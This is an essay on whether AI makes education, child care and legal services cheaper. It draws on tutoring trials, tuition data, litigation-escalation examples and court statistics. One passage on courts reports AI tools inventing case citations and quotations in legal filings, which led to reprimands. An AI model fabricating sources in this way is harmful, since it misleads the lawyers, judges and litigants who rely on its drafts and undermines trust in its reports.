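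Free medical advice from a chatbot is worth most to people who can't afford a doctor. Someone without insurance who learns that a rash will clear up by itself saves the price of a visit. But if the advice is to have a lump examined, they still need a scan and perhaps an operation, and somebody has to pay for both.

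## Whether AI lowers the cost of education

A chatbot can explain fractions as cheaply as it can explain a rash. But schools and colleges usually charge a single price for explaining things, looking after children, bringing students together and awarding qualifications. Cheap explanations alone may not make that price collapse.

### Four services at one price

American public schools spent $16,526 per pupil in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Census Bureau. They employed one teacher for every 15 or 16 pupils and paid teachers about $70,000 on average, so teachers' salaries came to about $4,500 per pupil, or 27% of spending. Teachers' pensions and health insurance bring the share to nearly 40%. The rest went to other staff, buildings, buses and meals.

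| What families get | What it costs in the United States | What AI can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | About $6,300 per pupil a year in teachers' pay and benefits | Explanations, practice, feedback and some marking |
| Supervision | About $13,000 a year for a younger child in day care | Very little, because an adult has to be there |
| Contact with other students | Rarely sold separately | Practice conversations, but not friends or future colleagues |
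| A credential | About $100 for an exam that many colleges accept in place of a course | Exam questions and marking, but not an employer's trust in the result |

The first two rows overlap, because a teacher who explains fractions is also keeping 20 children safe. Over a school year of about 1,200 hours, a public school costs about $14 an hour per pupil, less than many babysitters charge. Even if software did all the explaining, the school would still need an adult to supervise the children.

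Schools could save taxpayers money by giving each teacher more pupils. If AI let every teacher take a quarter more, spending per pupil would fall by about 8%. Saving teachers a little time does not have the same effect. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 causal studies of AI in education for Stanford University. In one of them, an English trial, ChatGPT cut science teachers' lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week, but schools pay teachers by the year, so their wage bill stayed the same.

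### What AI tutors have achieved

Human tutoring raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested a much cheaper substitute. Over two years they randomly assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools either to practise maths on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, or to continue with their usual remedial lessons. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year and raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14.

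Even those gains may not come from the AI, because practice on Khan Academy without an AI tutor seems to produce similar ones. The median pupil sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders have admitted that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students, and have redesigned it to start automatically.

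The programme was still very good value, at about $21 for each 0.1 standard deviations of learning. Human tutoring at $3,000 a year would cost about $1,000 for the same gain. But a school can't match a human tutor by buying four subscriptions per pupil, and the Tennessee schools still had to pay the adults who ran the sessions.

Tools that university teachers designed themselves produced larger gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths, data analysis and similar subjects. Instructors in randomly chosen classes built aids such as practice tutors and role-play exercises, while the other classes waited a term. In exams without AI, students with the new tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, though the estimate is imprecise (95% range 0.06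 to 0.59). The instructors kept teaching, so students learned more from the same staff, but the courses did not become cheaper to run.

AI may help pupils more where trained teachers are scarce. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Google's chatbot in half of their lessons for eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. Their pupils finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of those who had only ordinary lessons, and pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm set the tests. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports a similar gain of 0.23 standard deviations in English after six weeks of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Teachers led the sessions in both countries, so the AI made them more effective but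 did not replace them.

Some students do worse with an AI tutor. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university. Across sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. They also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, so some of the drop in grades may reflect missed work more than weaker knowledge. About 74% of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

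School pupils can also rely too heavily on AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that pupils in Turkey who had practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than pupils who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, though neither use has consistent effects. They found no good evidence yet on whether the gains last. The Tennessee pupils could reach a tutor with one click but mostly didn't, which suggests that a large part of a teacher's job is getting children to do the work.

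### Why free lectures did not make college cheap

Online courses were an early test of whether cheap instruction makes education cheap. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began publishing course materials for free in 2002, and from 2012 companies such as Coursera offered whole courses from famous universities. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), found that only about 3% of people who joined online courses from MIT and Harvard in 2017–18 completed them, compared with nearly half of those who had paid for a certificate.

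Lectures have always been a small part of the cost of college. A lecturer who earns $10,000 for teaching a course to 200 students costs $50 per student, so a free recording saves very little. It also comes without deadlines, classmates, someone to mark the essays or a degree. Universities lost few paying students to free recorded courses, so they had little reason to cut their prices.

Online teaching lowered some prices. David Deming and colleagues, in *Can Online Learning Bend the Higher Education Cost Curve?* (2015), found that American colleges with a larger share of online students charged lower tuition, and that the real price of full-time online undergraduate study fell between 2006 and 2013. Most of this teaching took place at for-profit chains and less selective public colleges. Deming and colleagues could not tell whether students learned as much as they would have in a classroom.

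Georgia Tech, a highly ranked public university, went further in 2014 by starting an online master's degree in computer science. It cost about $7,000, compared with roughly $45,000 for an out-of-state student on campus. Joshua Goodman, Julia Melkers and Amanda Pallais studied its first applicants in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (2019). The university had read applications in order of undergraduate grades until it had enough students, which created a cut-off that applicants did not know about. Applicants just above the cut-off were much more likely to enrol in a degree than those just below it, few of whom studied elsewhere.

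The cheap degree therefore mostly attracted people who would not otherwise have studied for one. The researchers estimated that the programme alone would increase the number of Americans earning a computer science master's each year by 7% or 8%. The programme is the best evidence that technology can cut the price of a respected credential by more than 80%. But most of its American students were mid-career and needed neither supervision nor a campus social life, both of which an 18-year-old may want.

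### Cheap learning and scarce places

A degree can raise a graduate's pay by teaching useful skills, or by showing employers that the graduate was already more able or diligent than other applicants. Michael Spence described the second effect, known as signalling, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In *The Case Against Education* (2018), Caplan attributed about 80% of the increase in pay from education to signalling, although many economists would put the share much lower.

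Suppose 100 graduates apply for ten good jobs, and employers choose the ten with the best degrees. If AI tutoring makes all 100 twice as skilled, they may do better work and the country may become richer, but 90 of them still miss out on those jobs. Parents who can afford it will keep paying for whatever puts their child ahead of the others, such as a human tutor or a famous college. Fred Hirsch called such advantages "positional" goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on other people not having them.

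Employers could weaken this contest by testing applicants' skills directly, and AI makes such tests cheaper. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A voice AI interviewed some of them in place of a human recruiter, but human recruiters made the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month.

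Employers show less sign of giving up on degrees. Many large American companies have announced they no longer require a degree for certain jobs. The Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School estimated in 2024 that these changes had affected fewer than one in 700 hires. Some companies had changed their job advertisements but kept hiring the same kinds of people.

AI may even increase the value of degrees by making other signals of ability less reliable. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) that clients on a freelancing website used to favour applicants who wrote tailored proposals. Once AI could write the proposals, they revealed little about the applicant. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications carried no information, the most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often. Employers who can no longer trust cover letters could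 set supervised tests, but it is easier to ask where someone went to college.

### Tuition, school spending and AI-based schools

The long rise in American tuition has stopped, at least for now. The table uses published prices from *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* (Ma, Warner and Edwards, 2026), with changes adjusted for inflation.

| | Tuition and fees, 2026–27 | Change over 10 years | Change over 30 years |
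|---|---|---|---|
| Public two-year college, local students | $4,210 | −12% | +35% |
| Public four-year college, students from the same state | $12,290 | −8% | +94% |
| Private non-profit four-year college | $46,350 | none | +68% |

Many students pay far less than this because they receive grants. According to APLU's *New College Board Data Show Tuition, Net Tuition and Fees, and Debt* (2025), new full-time in-state students at public four-year universities paid an average of $2,300 after grants in 2025–26, nearly 50% less than a decade earlier. Palmer's *Net College Tuition Prices Keep Falling* (2026) reports that net prices were still falling in November 2026.

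AI can't explain much of the fall in prices, which began before ChatGPT existed. APLU, which represents public universities, credits the universities' own cost control and state and federal money. To the extent that grants and subsidies lowered the price, taxpayers and donors are paying what students used to pay. Such a transfer can lower the price for students even while a college's costs keep rising.

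Cheaper tuition also would not reduce most of a student's expenses. Ma and colleagues put the full annual budget at a public four-year college at $32,030 for an in-state student, so free tuition would still leave nearly $20,000 for housing, food, books and travel. The National College Attainment Network calculated from 2023–24 data that, even after grants and federal loans, students were an average of $1,801 short of the cost of such a college (Sanchez, 2026, *NCAN Data Finds College Becoming Even Less Affordable*).

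Public schools were getting more expensive before AI reached many classrooms. Census Bureau figures show that spending per pupil rose from $10,700 in 2013 to $16,526 in 2023, an increase of about a fifth after inflation.

Private schools built around AI have not yet offered a cheaper alternative. At Alpha School, the best known, pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects with adaptive software. For 2025–26 it charged around $40,000 a year in Austin and up to $75,000 in San Francisco, though only $10,000 in Brownsville, Texas. Adults called guides, many of them on six-figure salaries, encourage the children and run workshops for the rest of the day. Alpha advertises very fast academic progress, but its families are mostly well off and chose the school, so their children might have done well anywhere. The Austin fee is more than twice what a public school spends per pupil,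 and it goes largely towards the part of the day when pupils aren't using the software.

### Child care

Child care is almost entirely supervision. Child Care Aware of America, a non-profit, put its average price at $13,128 a year in 2024, about a third of the median income of a single parent. Many states limit each adult to four babies. A child care worker earned about $32,000 a year in 2024, so one worker's wages came to at least $8,000 per baby, before rent, insurance or extra staff to cover long opening hours.

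AI can send a nursery's bills and manage its waiting list. If that work makes up a tenth of the nursery's costs, halving its cost would lower the price by 5%. The rest of the price depends on carers' pay, which tends to rise with pay elsewhere, as in Baumol's model. Child care could become cheaper if many laid-off office workers applied for these jobs and pushed wages down, but that would reduce the pay of people who already earn very little.

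Some parents who lost their jobs to AI would look after their own children and no longer need to pay for care. Others would need care to retrain or attend interviews, just when they could least afford it. Since November 2025, New Mexico has offered free child care to families at every income level, which the state expected to save them an average of $12,000 per child each year. The state pays the carers with public money, much of it from oil and gas.

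## Whether AI lowers the cost of legal help

Legal work, unlike child care, is largely reading and writing, which AI does well. How much this lowers a client's bill depends partly on whether the client has an opponent.

### A will and a lawsuit

American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, according to *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel 2025), so a simple will that takes two hours costs about $580. If AI drafts the will and the lawyer spends 20 minutes checking it, the bill at the same rate is about $100. Because a will has no opposing party to outdo, the client keeps the saving, provided that lawyers compete on price.

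In a lawsuit, each side has to do better than the other. Suppose two companies are fighting over $40,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the documents filed. Each document costs $1,000 to prepare. Both companies file ten, because an eleventh would raise a company's chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%, which is worth only $952.

AI then cuts the cost of a document to $250. The eleventh document is now well worth filing, and so are many more. Neither company has a reason to stop until both have filed 40:

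| | Documents per side | Cost per document | Total cost to both sides | Each side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $1,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| With AI, if nobody files more | 10 | $250 | $5,000 | 50% |
| With AI, after both respond | 40 | $250 | $20,000 | 50% |

The companies have saved nothing, and the judge has 80 documents to read instead of 20. But neither company can safely give up AI, because if only one had it, that company would file about 26 documents to its opponent's six and win 80% of the time.

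Real cases also depend on facts, and courts limit the length of many filings, so escalation would usually stop sooner. If the judge allowed each company only ten documents, the companies would keep the whole $15,000 saving.

### Has law stagnated?

The law professor Michael Abramowicz asks in a draft article, *The Cost of Justice at the Dawn of AI* (2024), whether law has stagnated in the way Baumol described and whether AI could reverse this.

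Legal services became 22% more expensive relative to American consumer prices as a whole between 2001 and 2023, according to *Law's Cost Disease*. This suggests that law has stagnated, but the statistics probably miss changes in quality. Abramowicz points out in *Has Law Become Stagnant?*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post summarising an earlier draft of that paper, that word processors and online databases may let lawyers achieve more in an hour. If an hour costs 22% more but accomplishes 50% more, the same legal work costs about 19% less. Nobody has a good way to measure how much more lawyers accomplish, because one side's success in court is the other side's failure.

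Abramowicz therefore looks at other evidence, including the 30% growth in the number of American lawyers between 2000 and 2022 without a comparable rise in court cases. He gives the most weight to the decline in trials. Trials ended 12% of federal civil cases in 1962 and about 1% in 2017.

High legal costs discourage trials by making it easier to settle. Suppose a plaintiff expects to win $60,000 and the defendant expects to lose $50,000. If a trial would cost each of them $15,000, the plaintiff will accept anything above $45,000 and the defendant will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $4,000 each, the plaintiff will want at least $56,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $54,000, so they go to trial.

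Trials may have declined for reasons other than rising costs. Since 1938, federal rules have let each side see much more of the other's evidence, which brings their expectations of the outcome closer together and can make them more likely to settle. Abramowicz replies that trials have declined gradually, in criminal as well as civil cases, and in England and Ontario too. This makes rising costs a plausible cause, but he accepts that he can't prove it.

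The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will AI Make Law Productive?* argues that AI will eventually make law a productive industry, though perhaps not within a decade. Models at the time invented sources, wrote dull prose and struggled with complex questions, but the article argues that better hardware and training should help. Models have improved a great deal since then, which supports the optimistic case.

Cheaper legal work could hurt some criminal defendants. Most American criminal cases end in a plea bargain, in which the defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter sentence. If prosecutors could prepare for trial cheaply, they could threaten more defendants with trial and demand longer sentences in plea bargains.

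### Why better AI may not be enough

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, are more doubtful. They distinguish the documents lawyers produce from the results clients want, such as a settled dispute. AI can make the documents cheap, but they see three obstacles to cheaper results: rules on who may practise law, escalation between opponents, and judges' limited time. They say escalation is not an obstacle for work such as wills.

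Their main evidence for escalation comes from electronic document search. Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Software made searching these documents much quicker than going through boxes of paper. But companies also had far more emails and files to search, and lawyers could pressure an opponent by demanding too much or burying useful pages among thousands of useless ones.

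Software that made searching cheaper did not guarantee cheaper lawsuits. Large American companies reported that their average spending on major lawsuits rose about 74%, from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, while consumer prices rose about 25%. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for each page used at trial. Companies that want less discovery have an interest in such figures, and bills might have risen even faster without the software.

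Business contracts can also grow longer because each side's lawyers try to outwit the other's. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016. Some of the extra pages may protect clients from real risks, so this growth is weaker evidence of waste.

Abramowicz and his more sceptical colleagues could both be right, because AI could make wills and simple contracts much cheaper while big lawsuits cost as much as ever. The example of the two companies also suggests that judges could do a lot to preserve the savings by limiting what each side may file or demand.

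### Who may give legal advice

In most American states, only licensed lawyers may apply the law to someone's particular situation, and only lawyers may own law firms. These rules can keep cheap help from people who need it. New York, for example, has a tick-box form for people whose creditors sue them, but one of the boxes is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision. A company that offered an AI to do the same job would face similar legal uncertainty.

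Arizona now lets non-lawyers own law firms, and Utah lets approved organisations apply for exemptions from its rules on both ownership and practice. According to Curl and colleagues, Arizona's authorised firms grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's fell from 39 to 11 after its supreme court tightened the entry requirements, even though its regulator had received only 20 complaints in total. These numbers are evidence that businesses want to enter the market, but they don't show whether clients pay less.

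England offers a clearer example of low prices. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield, a law firm built around AI, to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. At its launch, Garfield charged from £2 for a reminder letter and £50 for a document such as a claim form. A solicitor might charge several times the £50 for an hour's work, and in small claims the winner usually can't recover a lawyer's fees from the loser. Many businesses had therefore written off small debts.

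The regulator required Garfield to get its clients' approval for each step and did not let the system propose case law, because the risk of it inventing cases is high. Human solicitors remain responsible for its work. Garfield's price excludes the court fee, which was £455 for a £10,000 claim, about nine times what Garfield charged to prepare the form.

AI could lower fees even where the law bars it from giving advice. A 2017 survey by Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that lawyers collected payment for 1.6 hours of an average eight-hour day. A lawyer who charges $260 an hour would therefore collect $52 per hour at work. If software took over enough of the billing and client search to double the paid hours, the lawyer could charge $130 an hour and earn the same.

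### What lawyers charge now

Large law firms have so far raised their rates. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1% more than the year before. The highest rates for associates, who rank below partners, were approaching $2,500 an hour by September 2026, according to Law360 Pulse's *Associate Rates Hit $2,500 Per Hour, Outpacing Partner Hikes*. Revenue at large firms rose an average of 12.4% in the first half of 2026, and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes part of the demand to AI-related work.

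A higher hourly rate does not necessarily make the same job more expensive. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to six hours and the rate rises from $1,000 to $1,100, the bill falls from $10,000 to $6,600. But a firm that charges by the hour has little reason to finish sooner unless it has other work waiting. According to The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026), Clio reported in October 2026 that AI was raising the number of hours lawyers bill, while the legal software company Everlaw found that companies' own lawyers were using AI to send less work to outside firms.

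Fixed fees would give law firms more reason to save time, because a firm that charges a fixed fee keeps the savings from faster work as profit until a competitor offers a lower price. *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (LawFuel, 2026) reports that fixed fees cover a growing share of legal work in Britain.

### Going to court without a lawyer

Many people have stopped waiting for lawyers to get cheaper. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, leaving out those brought by prisoners:

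| | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with someone representing themselves | 11% | 16.8% |
| Number of such cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Entries in the court record per case, without a lawyer | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Entries in the court record per case, with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The last two rows count filings, orders and other events in the first 180 days, and the 2025 figures are for the second quarter. Activity rose by 38% in cases without lawyers and by 23% in cases with them. This is consistent with escalation, though the increase is much smaller than in the two-company example.

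The increase came almost entirely from people bringing lawsuits, mostly simpler ones such as civil rights and consumer credit cases. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI writing. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language and miss paraphrased AI text. False flags seem rare here, since the software flagged only one of 800 complaints written before 2023, though too few of those came from people without lawyers to be sure. Missed AI text would mean that AI use is even more common than the software detected. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits,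 excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

AI is the most likely explanation for much of the increase in lawsuits, although this evidence doesn't prove it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-representation also rose after the 2008 financial crisis. That rise was nearly 13% over six years, while the number of cases in 2025 was 79% above its earlier average.

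People who use AI to sue do not seem to win more often. Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed 63% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, compared with 60% before AI, and that outright wins stayed below 1%. *The New Pro Se* (2026), from the University of Miami's Law & AI Lab, found that courts dismissed 61% of complaints that appeared to be written with AI and 54% of the others. Chatbots may encourage people to bring weak cases that a lawyer would have advised them to drop.

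Even so, more people are getting something from suing. Settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, because many more people sued. Shah and Levy do not know how much money these settlements paid.

### Judges' time and invented cases

Courts can't easily expand to handle more lawsuits. Arbel expects AI to increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that moving all American spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%, and would take lawyers away from poor people.

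Federal cases are not yet taking longer. Shah and Levy found that about the same share finished within 180 days as before the pandemic. Some judges expect delays to grow. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge in Colorado predicts the federal court there will receive 7,000 civil cases in 2026, twice the usual number. Immigration petitions account for part of the increase. The founder of a legal AI company claims that eight out of ten hearings in state courts are delayed, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells a product to reduce delays.

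Invented citations waste time too. By late 2025, courts around the world had issued about 712 decisions on content that AI had made up, roughly 90% of them in 2025, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. In one American criminal appeal, a lawyer's AI tool cited real cases but invented quotations from them. The court reprimanded the lawyer and appointed a new one for the defendant, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*.

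A careful lawyer now has to check every quotation in an AI draft, and often those in the opponent's filings too. This checking adds to the cost of a case even when nobody has made anything up. Lee (2026) reports in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* that mortgage companies are among those paying lawyers to answer AI-written lawsuits that contain fabricated citations.

### Help for people who had none

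AI may help people who have never been able to hire a lawyer more than people who already do. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. They don't seek legal help for about three quarters of these problems, often because they expect it to cost too much.

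A price index for lawyers doesn't measure most of what these people could gain. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $500 deposit. Two hours with a lawyer would cost $584, so the tenant gives up. If a free chatbot helps the tenant write a letter that gets the deposit back, the tenant is $500 better off, even though no lawyer has lowered their fees. The landlord is $500 worse off, so cheap legal help works here much like a transfer the law already required.

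American households cut back on legal help for decades. Legal services fell from 0.435% of the consumer price basket in 1987 to 0.245% in 2016, even as their prices rose faster than inflation, according to Legal Evolution (2018). Households that stopped buying legal help because it was too expensive might start again if the price fell.

The largest gains could come from helping people respond to lawsuits. Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in three-quarters of them at least one side has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). More than 70% of people sued over debts lose automatically because they never reply, even though many of the claims are weak. A tool that explained the form and reminded them of the deadline could save some of them thousands of dollars.

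Debt collectors can use AI as well. Law360 Pulse's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that contract cases, which include debt claims, have been rising in state courts, and that a researcher at the National Center for State Courts suspects collectors or people without lawyers may be using AI to write them. Collectors file in bulk and are likely to adopt tools that save them money, while someone who is afraid to open a letter from the court may never ask a chatbot about it. If AI makes it cheaper to sue over a $600 debt and most debtors still don't reply, many poor households will be worse off.
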